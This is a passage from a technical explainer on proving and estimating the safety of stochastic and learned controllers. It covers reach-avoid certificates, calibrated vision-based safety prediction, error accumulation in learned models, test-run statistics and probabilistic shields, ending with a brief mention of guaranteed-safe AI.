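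$$p \le h(s_0) \le V(s_0).$$

The value function satisfies the corresponding conditions with equality, as in the reach-avoid recursion. The inequalities are easier to satisfy, but any slack in them lowers h. Similarly, B + ck for pure safety lies above the probability of failure, and the conditions don't limit how far above.

In the first of the three tasks, the starting region lies right beside the target, and the noise moves the point by at most 0.01 per step. A controller that pushes back with a force of 0.8 times the horizontal position reaches the target in a single step, whatever the noise. The best achievable probability is therefore 100%, compared with a proved bound of 93.3%. The learned policy may be worse than this simple controller, but most of the 6.7-percentage-point difference is probably due to the looseness of the proof.

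Some slack is hard to avoid, because the value function can jump at the edge of an obstacle, whereas the certificate has to be continuous. A deadline adds more. The value function depends on the number of steps left, and a single function of the state can't follow it. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, therefore use a separate polynomial $R_i$ for each number i of remaining steps. With no steps left, the polynomial must be at most 0 outside the target. For i ≥ 1, they require

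$$R_i(s) \le \mathbb{E}[R_{i-1}(s')] + \beta_i$$

at safe states outside the target, where $\beta_i$ allows for an imperfect fit. The polynomials must also stay at or below 1 in the target and 0 at unsafe states. The reach-avoid probability within N steps is then at least

$$R_N(s_0) - \sum_{i=1}^N \beta_i.$$

Each $\beta_i$ has to cover only the worst misfit at its own step. A single function loses its largest misfit N times, like the term cN in the safety bound. (Mazouz and colleagues add another small constant at each step, since a polynomial can't easily be exactly zero over a whole region, and subtract the last of these constants from the bound.)

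In the worst case, this multiplies the computation by (N + 1)³, which is 1,331 for ten steps and about a million for a hundred. The computation also grows with the cube of the number of terms in each polynomial. A degree-4 polynomial has 15 terms in two dimensions and 210 in six, so the computation increases about 2,700-fold. Mazouz and colleagues report that several low-degree polynomials are often a better compromise than one of high degree. Their optimisation finds all the polynomials at once, but it assumes polynomial dynamics and a polynomial controller, so it can't directly check a typical neural network.

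They also give a version with one function for all steps, and show that the certificate of Žikelić and colleagues is a special case. However, the stated conditions for this version are too weak. For example, if a robot never moves, a function that equals 1 at its starting state and falls smoothly to 0 at the edge of the safe region satisfies every condition, which would wrongly imply that the robot reaches the target with probability 1. The proof is by induction, starting with no steps left, when the value function is 0 outside the target, but no condition keeps the single function at or below 0 there. The time-varying version includes such a condition, and the 2022 certificate excludes the motionless robot by requiring a strict decrease.

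### Building the inequalities into training

The learn-and-check loop checks the certificate only after each round of training. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) instead includes the worst case over each cell in the quantity that training minimises. A program computes limits on the certificate for every cell and adds up the possible violations. Once the total reaches zero, the inequalities hold everywhere, which completes the proof. At regular intervals, the program splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the inequalities by a wide margin.

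The method applies to continuous-time systems, where there is no next step to average over. In one dimension, if f(x) is the drift (the average velocity) and g(x) the strength of the noise, the average rate of change of U is

$$f(x)\,U'(x) + \tfrac12\, g(x)^2\, U''(x).$$

This has to be negative at every safe state outside the target. The second term is there because random motion raises the average of a function that curves upwards, as when the noise added 0.0002 to x² earlier. The certificate therefore needs a second derivative, so it can't be the common type of network made of straight-line pieces.

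Kong and colleagues first tested certificates for systems with fixed behaviour. They compared their method with an earlier one by Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, which trains a network and then checks it. The test systems were a pendulum with a trained controller and versions of a standard random process with noise that depends on the state. Every completed run proved a reach-avoid probability of at least 0.95.

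| System | Earlier method | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 dimensions | 49,306 cells, 2 minutes | 9,227 cells, 7 minutes |
| Random process, 2 dimensions | 92,911 cells, 54 seconds | 607 cells, 14 seconds |
| Random process, 3 dimensions | out of memory | 7,319 cells, 11 minutes |
| Random process, 4 dimensions | not run | 61,228 cells, 71 minutes |
| Random process, 5 dimensions | not run | 342,208 cells, 32 hours |

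Adding a fifth dimension multiplied the computing time by 27. If adding a sixth did the same, the proof would take about five weeks. The simulated quadcopter that flew between obstacles had a twelve-dimensional state.

Training a controller and its certificate together worked for systems with up to three dimensions. The hardest case was a model of the XV-15, a NASA aircraft with tilting rotors, which had to go from near-hover to forward flight. Training took 23 hours and used 167,411 cells. The proved probability was again 0.95, but every simulated run succeeded, so this bound may be quite loose too.

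To handle more dimensions, Kong and colleagues check the inequalities only at random states and adjust only the last layer of the certificate, which turns the problem into a linear program. With a million samples, this took about a minute and a half for the random process in ten dimensions. The result holds with very high confidence, but it allows the inequalities to fail on up to 0.013% of the state space, measured by the sampling distribution.

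In ten dimensions, a region can be wide and still have very little volume. With uniform sampling, a cube 41% as wide as the state space in every direction makes up only 0.013% of its volume. A run could pass through such a region, where the certificate would guarantee nothing. The reported reach-avoid probability of 0.999994 therefore holds only if the inequalities also hold in the unchecked part. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this condition and present the method as a way to examine high-dimensional systems with a small chance of violation.

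### When no certificate turns up

A failed search doesn't show that the controller is unsafe. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*. They tested several kinds of certificate on a task from Žikelić and colleagues, in which a point moves towards the origin with very small noise. The equations imply that every run reaches the target within two steps, so the true probability is 1. The searches only had to prove a lower bound of 0.8, with at most ten rounds of training and checking.

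| What the certificate requires | Two layers of 4 units | Two layers of 8 units |
|---|---|---|
| Fall by a fixed amount ε (2022 condition) | failed after 153 seconds | proved in 31 seconds |
| Fall by a fixed percentage | failed after 61 seconds | proved in 14 seconds |
| Discounted lower bound on success | proved in 22 seconds | proved in 33 seconds |
| Arrival, plus safety for ever | failed after 361 seconds | failed after 662 seconds |

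The system is the same in both columns, but doubling the width of the network made two failed proofs succeed. The discounted bound is a function h that satisfies $h(s) \le \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')]$ outside the target, with λ slightly below 1. Without the discount, a motionless robot could pass. The last row requires one function to prove that the system stays safe forever and another to prove that it reaches the target. The first proof is impossible for a bounded safe region with Gaussian noise, even if the system always reaches its target before leaving the region.

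The 2022 condition is restrictive because it assumes that the system can never leave the region where the certificate is defined. Cao and colleagues point out that for many systems the only such region is the entire space. One remedy is to require the certificate to be at least 1/(1 − p) outside the region as well.

On two other systems, the neural search found no certificate of any kind it tried. Convex optimisation found polynomial certificates for both, proving probabilities of up to 0.65 for the first and 0.90 for the second. The largest of these problems took about 18 seconds. The convex approach only works for polynomial dynamics. On a fourth system, which includes a sine function, the neural search with the discounted bound proved a probability of 0.6 in just under three minutes.

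If the true success probability from a given starting state is strictly above p, some function satisfies the discounted condition for that state. But the function may be too complicated for a small network or a low-degree polynomial, the training may not find it, or the grid may be too coarse to confirm it. When a search fails, the cause could be any of these or a bad controller, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

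Žikelić and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when they started from policies trained for only 20 rounds of reinforcement learning instead of 100. With the policy fixed, the search for a certificate failed on all three tasks. When the loop could also change the policy, it proved bounds of 96.7% for the point and 80.9% for the two obstacles, but still failed on the pendulum. They describe the original policies as unsafe, though the failed searches alone don't establish that. The loop may have made the policies safer, or just easier to prove safe. The 96.7% bound is higher than the 93.3% proved for the same task after five times as much initial training, so the result depends partly on how the search happens to go.

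Evidence against a controller has to come from other sources, such as simulation or a proven upper bound on its success probability. If the controller fails in 300 of 1,000 simulated runs, its success probability is very unlikely to be as high as 0.8. Cao and colleagues show that reversing the inequalities in one of their conditions gives an upper bound on the reach-avoid probability. If that bound is 0.7, no valid certificate for 0.8 can exist.

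## A racing car steered from camera images: when the model is learned

Proving a certificate requires the exact equations of motion. For a car that steers from camera images, engineers would also need an equation that gives the thousands of pixels in an image from the car's position, and they usually don't have one. In *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2024) therefore train a model to predict safety from the images. One neural network drives a simulated racing car, and a separate predictor uses the latest images to estimate how likely the car is to be on the track k steps later, so that a person or a backup controller could take over in time.

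Their prediction concerns only the state at step k. A car that leaves the track at step 40 and is back on it at step 60 counts as safe for k = 60. The predicted quantity is therefore at least as high as the safety probability. To predict the safety probability, a designer can train on a label that is 1 only if the car is on the track at all k steps.

### Predicting directly or forecasting first

The direct predictor is a network that takes recent images and outputs a score for "safe". It learns from recorded drives, where each image sequence is labeled with what happened k steps later. Mao and colleagues used 240,000 samples for training and 60,000 each for calibration, validation and testing. Changing the horizon k requires retraining the network.

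In the alternative approach, an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and restore images) reduces each image to a short list of numbers. A second network forecasts this list k steps ahead, and the autoencoder turns the forecast back into an image. An evaluator then checks whether the car in that image is on the track.

Forecast images are distorted, and they have no true label because the car was never actually in the situations they show. One evaluator for the racing car measured the brightness of the pixels around the car, which always appears at the same place in the frame. It also had to check whether the forecast had inverted the colours.

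Mao and colleagues expected forecasting to do better than direct prediction over long horizons, but in 2024 the direct predictors did better. The successor paper, *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025), reports that forecasting did better. The table shows three of its predictors for the racing car. The F1 score combines the share of "safe" predictions that are correct with the share of safe cases that the predictor identifies, and a perfect score is 100.

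| Predictor | F1, 60 steps | F1, 120 steps | F1, 180 steps | Off-track cases labelled safe, 180 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, convolutional network | 88 | 80 | 74 | 54% |
| Forecasting, recurrent network | 86 | 74 | 74 | 35% |
| Forecasting, transformer with discrete codes | 95 | 89 | 79 | 36% |

The reversal depends heavily on the design in the last row. The simpler forecasting network's F1 score is still no better than the direct one's, although it misses fewer dangerous cases. At 180 steps, every predictor in the comparison labelled more than a third of the off-track cases as safe.

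### From scores to probabilities

When the outcome is this uncertain, a probability is more useful than a label. A predictor is calibrated if the car is safe in 80% of the cases with a prediction of 0.8, and likewise for every other value. Raw network scores tend to be overconfident, so Mao and colleagues correct them with a function fitted to held-out data. For the racing car, isotonic regression worked best. It fits a non-decreasing step function from scores to observed frequencies.

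They measure the result by the expected calibration error. To compute it, they sort the predictions into bins, take the gap between the average prediction and the share of safe cases in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. If the average prediction in a bin is 0.95 and the car was safe in 85% of those cases, the gap is 0.10. The next table gives the error before and after correction. The physical car is a small camera-driven model car that must keep to the right-hand lane.

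| Car and horizon | Direct, convolutional network | Forecasting, transformer with discrete codes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 60 steps | 0.072 → 0.008 | 0.014 → 0.001 |
| Simulated, 180 steps | 0.139 → 0.009 | 0.052 → 0.0002 |
| Physical, 30 steps | 0.066 → 0.029 | 0.066 → 0.004 |
| Physical, 90 steps | 0.280 → 0.075 | 0.221 → 0.146 |

Calibration nearly removes the error in simulation, but much of it remains on the physical car at the longest horizon, where the forecasting predictor is less well calibrated than the direct one.

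### What the calibration guarantees

Mao and colleagues bound the remaining error with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set a limit on the next one. They divide the validation data into bins of equal size and treat each bin as follows.

1. Draw N samples from the bin at random, with replacement.
2. Compute the gap between their average prediction and their share of safe outcomes.
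3. Repeat this M times and take roughly the 95th percentile of the gaps as the bound c.

If someone draws another N samples in the same way, the new gap is equally likely to have any rank among all M + 1 gaps, so it exceeds c with probability at most 5%.

The guarantee covers averages over N samples from the same bin of the same validation data, not individual images. Suppose half of the images in a bin show straights, where the car stays safe with probability 0.99, and the other half show tight bends, where the probability is 0.81. A prediction of 0.9 for all of them has no calibration error, but it is too optimistic for the tight bends, where someone might want to intervene.

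The size of c also depends on N. Even a perfect prediction of 0.9 would have a bound of about 0.06 with N = 100, because the share of safe cases varies from one draw to the next.

In the 2025 tests, the bounds contained the observed errors about 96% of the time for the simulated car and 98.5% for the physical one. The average bound for the simulated car was 0.092. An extended version of the first paper, *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (2023), reports the same average, with bounds averaging about 0.016 for the direct predictors and 0.245 for the forecasting ones. At 200 steps, one forecasting predictor has a bound of 0.41, so when it predicts 0.8, the true share could be anywhere above 0.39.

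The 2024 paper gives a much smaller average, 0.022. Its printed algorithm selects a gap near the median instead of the 95th percentile. The bounds are too small if Mao and colleagues computed them that way.

A more recent approach directly limits the probability of the more serious mistake, labeling an unsafe trajectory as safe. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a network trained on images and text to label a planned trajectory in a camera image as safe or unsafe, and gets this limit from calibration adapted to the type of scene. Like other conformal guarantees, this one assumes that new scenes and calibration scenes are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A change in the weather can break that assumption.

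### Darkness, blur and faulty steering

The "out-of-distribution" images tested in the 2025 paper are distorted forecasts rather than images of new driving conditions. For the racing car, adjusting the evaluator to give consistent answers on altered copies of an image reduced the share of unsafe images labelled safe from 53% to 7%. This fixes a flaw in the forecasting method but provides little evidence about driving in the dark.

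In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) drove a small physical car around a 20-metre indoor track under conditions the calibrator had not seen in training: low light, a blurred camera, noise added to the throttle and steering commands, and processing delays. The table gives the expected calibration error, averaged over horizons up to 50 steps.

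| Method | Dark | Blur | Faulty commands | Delay | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.365 | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.259 | 0.274 |
| Best earlier method | 0.266 | 0.136 | 0.152 | 0.181 | 0.184 |
| New method | 0.165 | 0.098 | 0.076 | 0.127 | 0.116 |

The new method uses the autoencoder as an alarm. If the autoencoder can't restore an image well, the image probably differs from the training data, and the calibrator lowers its confidence. It does so by dividing the log-odds of the prediction by a number T:

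$$\ln\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}.$$

With T = 2, a prediction of 0.95 becomes 0.81. Larger values of T bring it closer to 0.5 but never below, so a wrong prediction of "safe" becomes less confident without turning into a warning.

A mean error of 0.116 is about what a predictor would get by always answering 0.5, because the car was safe in 63%, 71%, 48% and 43% of the frames in the four conditions. The new predictions are still more useful than a constant answer because they usually rank safe cases above unsafe ones, though less reliably at longer horizons. In the dark at 50 steps, the underlying network gave a randomly chosen safe case a higher score than a randomly chosen unsafe one only 55% of the time. Calibration can make the predicted probabilities reflect that uncertainty, but it can't add the information needed to tell safe cases from unsafe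 ones.

Mao, Wu and colleagues also built a separate alarm for steering faults and delays, which don't change individual images. It didn't significantly improve calibration. A car with faulty steering soon drifts into unusual positions, where the images look unusual too.

### When the camera can't show the danger

Some dangers don't become visible in time to avoid them. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 °C. The filter relied on a world model, which learns to forecast how the robot's surroundings will change. In 20 trials, a filter with an ordinary and a thermal camera always lifted the pan in time, while one with only the ordinary camera failed 85% of the time.

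In their other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. An ordinary camera shows a spill once it happens, but not whether the bottle is full beforehand. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that caused one. Adding a touch sensor reduced the number of such underestimates to one. The bottle had been empty in half of the training runs, so even a well-calibrated camera-only model would have underestimated the risk in these trials, where the bottle was always full.

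Lesser and Oishi (2014), in *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, warn that a planner may overstate the probability of success if it assumes perfect knowledge of the state. A controller that knows the state can ignore the extra information, so its best probability of success is at least as high as that of a controller without it. They don't measure the difference, but it can be large. Suppose a car must take ten bends, and poor visibility makes it misjudge its position at each one with probability 0.05, independently. If every misjudgement takes it off the track, it completes the lap with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, whereas a planner that assumes a perfect view would compute a probability of 1.

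The correct calculation replaces the unknown state with a weight σ(s) for every possible state s. The weight is proportional to the probability, given the observations, that the system is in s and has been safe at every earlier step. After action a and a new observation y, the update for finitely many states is

$$\sigma_{t+1}(s') \;\propto\; O(y \mid s') \sum_{s\in K} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\sigma_t(s),$$

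where O(y | s′) is the probability of observing y in state s′. The sum runs only over the safe region K, which removes runs that have already failed. The ordinary probabilities of the current state aren't enough. If the car may be in one of two places, and it could have reached one of them only by leaving the track, the controller should act as if it were in the other, because only there can the run still succeed.

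Lesser and Oishi prove that dynamic programming over these weights gives the best policy. But the value function now needs an entry for every possible set of weights, so they consider a direct solution impractical and report no computed probabilities.

### How one-step errors add up

A learned model has errors even when the state is observed perfectly, and planning over many steps can magnify them. Suppose the learned distribution Q of the next state differs from the true distribution P by at most η in total variation, for every state and action. The probabilities that P and Q assign to any set of next states then differ by at most η. For a fixed policy, how far can the N-step safety probability computed with Q be from the true one?

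For any function f with values between 0 and 1, the mean of f is the integral of Pr(f > c) over c from 0 to 1. Each of these probabilities differs by at most η between P and Q, so the two means also differ by at most η. Let $V_t$ be the true value function of the policy, $\hat V_t$ the one computed with the learned model, and $e_t$ the largest difference between them. Inside the safe region,

$$|V_t-\hat V_t| \;\le\; \big|\mathbb{E}_P[V_{t+1}]-\mathbb{E}_Q[V_{t+1}]\big| + \mathbb{E}_Q\big|V_{t+1}-\hat V_{t+1}\big| \;\le\; \eta + e_{t+1}.$$

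Outside it, both values are 0. At the last step they are equal, so $e_N = 0$ and therefore

$$e_0 \le N\eta.$$

The same argument applies to reach-avoid probabilities. With η = 0.001 and N = 100, the error can reach 0.1, which is more than many permitted failure rates. The actual error can be close to this bound. If the true car leaves the track with probability 0.001 at every step and the learned model omits this, the model predicts a safety probability of 1, but the true value is 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905, an error of about 0.095.

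An η of 0.001 is already demanding. If the car's sideways error at each step is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the model must predict its mean to within a quarter of a millimetre. If a planner also uses the model to choose the policy, the chosen policy can be up to 2Nη worse than the best one, because the model's estimate may be Nη too high for the chosen policy and Nη too low for the best.

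A direct predictor avoids this accumulation because it makes one prediction for the whole period. But its errors can still be large, and a planner can't use it to predict what would happen under a different policy.

### Worst cases within an interval

One remedy is an interval model, which in the heating problem allowed for differences within a grid cell. *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (2021) uses such a model when the noise distribution is unknown. The method assumes a known linear system with independent noise added at each step. It collects noise samples, counts how many would take the system into each cell, and turns the counts into probability intervals that hold with a chosen confidence.

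Let I(s, a) be the set of distributions that the intervals allow. The recursion takes the worst of them at every step:

$$V_t(s)=\mathbf{1}_T(s)+\mathbf{1}_{K\setminus T}(s)\,\max_a\ \min_{p\,\in\, I(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_{t+1}(s').$$

To find the minimum, the program first gives every next state the lower limit of its probability. It then assigns the remaining probability to the states with the lowest values, up to their upper limits. The lower bound is valid if all intervals contain the true probabilities. If the bound is too low, the method collects more noise samples to narrow the intervals.

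*Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions* (2023), an overview of this line of work, describes an experiment with a drone at several levels of turbulence. In weak turbulence, the controller took a short but narrow path to the target.

The number of samples can matter as much as the turbulence. Suppose a narrow path has had no crashes in 50 trial flights, and a wide one has had 10 crashes in 1,000. The narrow path has the higher raw success rate, 100% against 99%. But at 95% confidence, the lower limits on the success probability are about 0.94 for the narrow path and 0.98 for the wide one, so a cautious planner takes the wide path.

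Intervals would also have shown that the "lower bounds" for the simulated quadcopter were inflated. If none of the 200 recorded flights for a command hits a wall, the estimated risk is zero, but the 95% upper limit is about 1.5%. If each of 40 commands carries a 1.5% risk, the success probability is only 0.55. With 20,000 flights per command and still no collisions, the same calculation would give 0.994.

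Many intervals must also hold at the same time. If a model has 1,000 intervals and the designer wants 99% confidence that all of them hold, the designer can simply allow each a 1 in 100,000 chance of error. With 200 flights per command, the guaranteed success probability then drops from 0.55 to about 0.10. The worst-case calculation is also pessimistic because it allows the distribution to change at every step, although the true one stays the same.

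*Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022) widens the intervals to cover uncertainty about the equations themselves, such as when friction is constant but unknown. The planner again maximises the worst-case probability. This method still requires a description of the motion and a grid, so it doesn't extend directly to raw camera images.

### Averaging over plausible models

Another remedy is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Training narrows this distribution to weights that fit the data. Each draw from it is a complete model of the car. Where data are scarce, the predictions from different draws should differ, and the planner can treat that difference as a warning.

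Suppose models in which the car never leaves the track have a total probability of 0.9, and models in which it leaves the track with probability 0.01 per step have a total probability of 0.1. If the program draws a new model at every step, the average risk is 0.001 per step, and the computed probability of staying safe for 100 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905. But the car's true behaviour doesn't change from step to step, so the program should draw one model and keep it for the whole run. The safety probability is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.937.

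That average obscures a 0.1 probability that the car will fail in 63% of its runs, however many it makes. A cautious designer could instead report the safety probability met or exceeded by 95% of the drawn models, which here is only 0.37.

Exact Bayesian calculations are impractical for large networks, so programs use approximations. One that takes little computation, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the output varies. Mao, Wu and colleagues tested it as an alarm for the four changed conditions. Its average score was 0.485, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The autoencoder's restoration error scored 0.830. The test covered one approximation on one small car, but it shows that disagreement between sampled networks can fail to reveal unfamiliar conditions. Averaging over plausible models also can't account for a danger that all of them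 leave out.

### Counting test runs

Direct testing needs no model at all. If the true failure probability is p, then n independent runs all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. To rule out values of p that would make this less than 5% likely, solve

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because ln 20 is almost exactly 3. With 300 successful runs, one can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To support one failure in a million, a car would need about three million clean runs.

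The result holds for any controller, including one that steers from images, and its error doesn't grow with the horizon because every run tests the whole trajectory. But each run must last the full horizon, and the starting states and conditions must be a random sample of those in actual use. If 5% of real drives are in the dark and all the tests were in daylight, a 1% limit on the failure rate from the tests allows an overall failure rate of up to 0.95 × 1% + 5% ≈ 6%, since every drive in the dark could fail.

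The rule also assumes that the engineers fix the controller before testing. Suppose they train 20 controllers, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and keep any that completes 300 runs without failure. Each passes with probability 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, so the chance that at least one passes is about 63%, and its clean record would be mostly luck. They therefore have to test the chosen controller again on new runs.

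## Blocking risky actions: from Pac-Man to proposals for general AI

Test runs are weak evidence about a controller that is still learning, because it changes with every update and tries some actions at random. A shield can limit the damage during learning by blocking actions whose computed risk is too high. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues tried this in the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts (*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, 2020).

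### Scoring each move

The shield needs a model of the ghosts. Jansen and colleagues watched each ghost in small mazes and counted how often it took each turning, depending on roughly where Pac-Man was. They used these frequencies as the ghost's transition probabilities in larger mazes. The dots earn points but don't affect whether a ghost catches Pac-Man, so the safety model leaves them out. For the classic maze, this reduces the number of states from about $10^{50}$ to $10^{12}$.

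Let R(s, a) be the lowest achievable probability of being caught within ten steps if Pac-Man makes move a now and plays as safely as possible afterwards. The same backward recursion as in the heating problem gives this number. The shield allows a move only if

$$\delta\,R(s,a)\ \le\ \min_b R(s,b),$$

and the learning program picks among the moves that remain. With δ = 0.5, a move may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1 only the safest moves remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. Jansen and colleagues don't give the value of δ in their experiments, but they lowered it temporarily whenever Pac-Man stopped making progress.

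The rule compares risks by their ratio, so its strictness depends on how risky the safest move is. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows a risk of up to 0.8 if the safest move has a risk of 0.4, but it blocks every move with any risk if the safest move has none.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, reported results for 300 training games and ten games afterwards. Each cell of the table gives the result without the shield, then with it.

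| Maze | Ghosts | Average training score | Training games won | Later games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 5 | 1 | 94 → 391 | 46% → 85% | 30% → 100% |
| 11 × 6 | 1 | −141 → 613 | 22% → 83% | 60% → 90% |
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −236 → 259 | 8% → 52% | 10% → 80% |
| 17 × 5 | 1 | 114 → 799 | 31% → 89% | 60% → 100% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 → −41 | 1% → 7% | 0% → 10% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 → 340 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

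The shield helps a lot against one ghost, although ten wins in ten games show only that the probability of winning is above 0.74, with 95% confidence. In the largest maze, the shield raised the score by 469 points, but Pac-Man won no games with it. Pac-Man gains 10 points per dot and loses 1 per step and 500 when caught, so it must have collected more than 84 dots on average before a ghost caught it.

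Jansen and colleagues attribute the losses to the short horizon, since looking ten steps ahead isn't enough to avoid being encircled. Another simplification may have contributed. To save computing time, they calculate the risk from each ghost separately and then combine the results. Suppose a ghost approaches from each end of a corridor that has no side exits. Pac-Man could escape either ghost alone, so both calculations give a low risk, even though the two ghosts together are certain to trap it.

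A shield can also help if it covers only the most dangerous places. Without a shield, a forklift in a simulated warehouse completed its deliveries without a collision in 16% of training runs. Shielding the two crossings nearest the exit raised this to 31%, and shielding eight crossings raised it to 71%.

### A fresh allowance at every step

R(s, a) is calculated as if the learner will play as safely as possible after the current move, but the learner can take another risk on the next one. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can make a violation likely even though the shield allows each one.

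For example, suppose a shield allows any action that raises the risk by at most 1 percentage point above the lowest achievable risk. At each step, a robot can move carefully, with no risk of crashing, or hurry, with a 1% risk. After each hurried step without a crash, the lowest achievable risk is still zero, so the shield lets the robot hurry again. If it hurries 100 times, it survives with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

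The ratio rule from Pac-Man would prevent this, since it blocks every risky move when a safe one exists. But *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where that rule fails too. We can picture it as a robot that has to cross three roads. At each of the first two roads, it can wait for a gap, which is safe, or cross at once, which fails with probability 0.1. At the third road, the probability of failure is 0.1 whatever the robot does.

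The lowest achievable risk is 0.1, and hurrying at one road raises it to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows any risk up to 0.2, so it lets the robot hurry at the first road. If nothing goes wrong there, the remaining risks are the same as before, so the shield lets the robot hurry at the second road too. The total risk of hurrying at both is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. To keep the total below 0.2, the shield's decision at the second road would have to depend on what the robot did at the first.

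### Giving the whole run one budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem by adding a risk budget q to the state. The budget is the highest probability of failure still allowed from that point on. Whenever the learner picks an action a, it also picks a budget q(s′) for every possible next state, subject to

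$$\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,q(s')\ \le\ q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q(s')\ \ge\ \beta(s').$$

Here β(s′) is an upper bound on the lowest achievable probability of failure from s′, computed beforehand. It equals 1 at unsafe states.

These conditions keep the probability of failure at or below the budget, however long the run. With no steps left, that probability is 0 at a safe state and 1 at an unsafe one, where the budget is also 1. If the bound holds for k steps, it also holds for k + 1. From a safe state, the probability of failure over k + 1 steps is the average of the k-step probabilities from the next states. This is at most the average of those states' budgets, which is at most q.

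If the hurrying robot starts with a budget of 0.05, it has to set aside 0.01 for its first hurried step, because the step has a 0.01 probability of a crash and the budget after a crash must be 1. If the step succeeds, the new budget is (0.05 − 0.01)/0.99 ≈ 0.040. After five successful hurried steps, about 0.001 is left, which isn't enough for a sixth. The total risk of the five steps is 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049.

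Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on a Pac-Man game with one ghost, up to 1,000 steps and a total risk limit of 1%. The safety model had more than 100,000 states. The learner stayed within the limit throughout training and earned more reward than constrained policy optimisation and PPO-Lagrangian. It learned somewhat more slowly than plain PPO, and much more slowly in two other tasks where the direct route to the goal was too dangerous and it had to find a safer one.

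The budget limits the same quantity as a joint chance constraint, so it allows the same unwelcome behaviour. A courier could still use its budget to skip the most expensive deliveries.

### Why a filter has to block some acceptable policies

With a budget, the learner has to decide in advance how to divide the risk. A simpler shield would not require this and would block an action only if the action made the overall policy too risky. Heck and colleagues prove that no such shield can exist in general.

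In their proof, chance sends a robot to one of two rooms with equal probability. In each room it can take a safe action or a dangerous one that is certain to fail, and the limit on the probability of failure is 0.5. A robot that takes the dangerous action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but one that takes it in both always fails. The shield sees the robot in only one room per run. If it allows the dangerous action in both rooms, it lets through the policy that always fails. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit. The same problem arises for every limit strictly between 0 and 1.

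The budget avoids the problem because the learner divides the 0.5 before it enters a room. For example, it can give one room a budget of 1 and the other 0, or give each 0.5 and choose at random inside.

Heck and colleagues instead build a shield from a log of the controller's choices. At first, the shield allows only the safest actions. They then go through the log and add each choice if every policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. In the two-room example, the shield allows the dangerous action in whichever room appears first in the log.

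They compared it with a shield that allows a fixed margin above the lowest achievable risk. The table shows results for a simulated delivery drone whose controller ignores safety. Without a shield, this controller fails with probability 0.240.

| Limit | Fixed margin: failure probability | Actions allowed | Built from a log: failure probability | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 21% | 0.010 | 22% |
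| 0.05 | 0.001 | 21% | 0.050 | 26% |
| 0.20 | 0.240 | 100% | 0.200 | 66% |

The fixed margin blocks either most actions or none, and in the last row it breaks the limit. The shield built from a log uses the permitted risk almost exactly, but it needs a lot of data. In most tests it took about 40,000 logged choices to get close to its final share of allowed actions.

The shield can also learn while the controller is in use, as long as it changes only between runs. In the two-room example, a shield that updated itself during a run would allow the dangerous action in whichever room the robot was in, because it had not yet allowed that action anywhere, so the robot would always fail.

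All these guarantees apply to the model, not directly to the real system. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to learn a model for the shield when none is available beforehand.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a similar approach for AI systems that are highly autonomous and general or that work in safety-critical settings. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

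In the notation used for robots and aircraft, the world model M supplies the transition probabilities and the specification supplies the acceptable set G. The specification can also include a limit ε on the probability of harm, and the verifier then has to prove that

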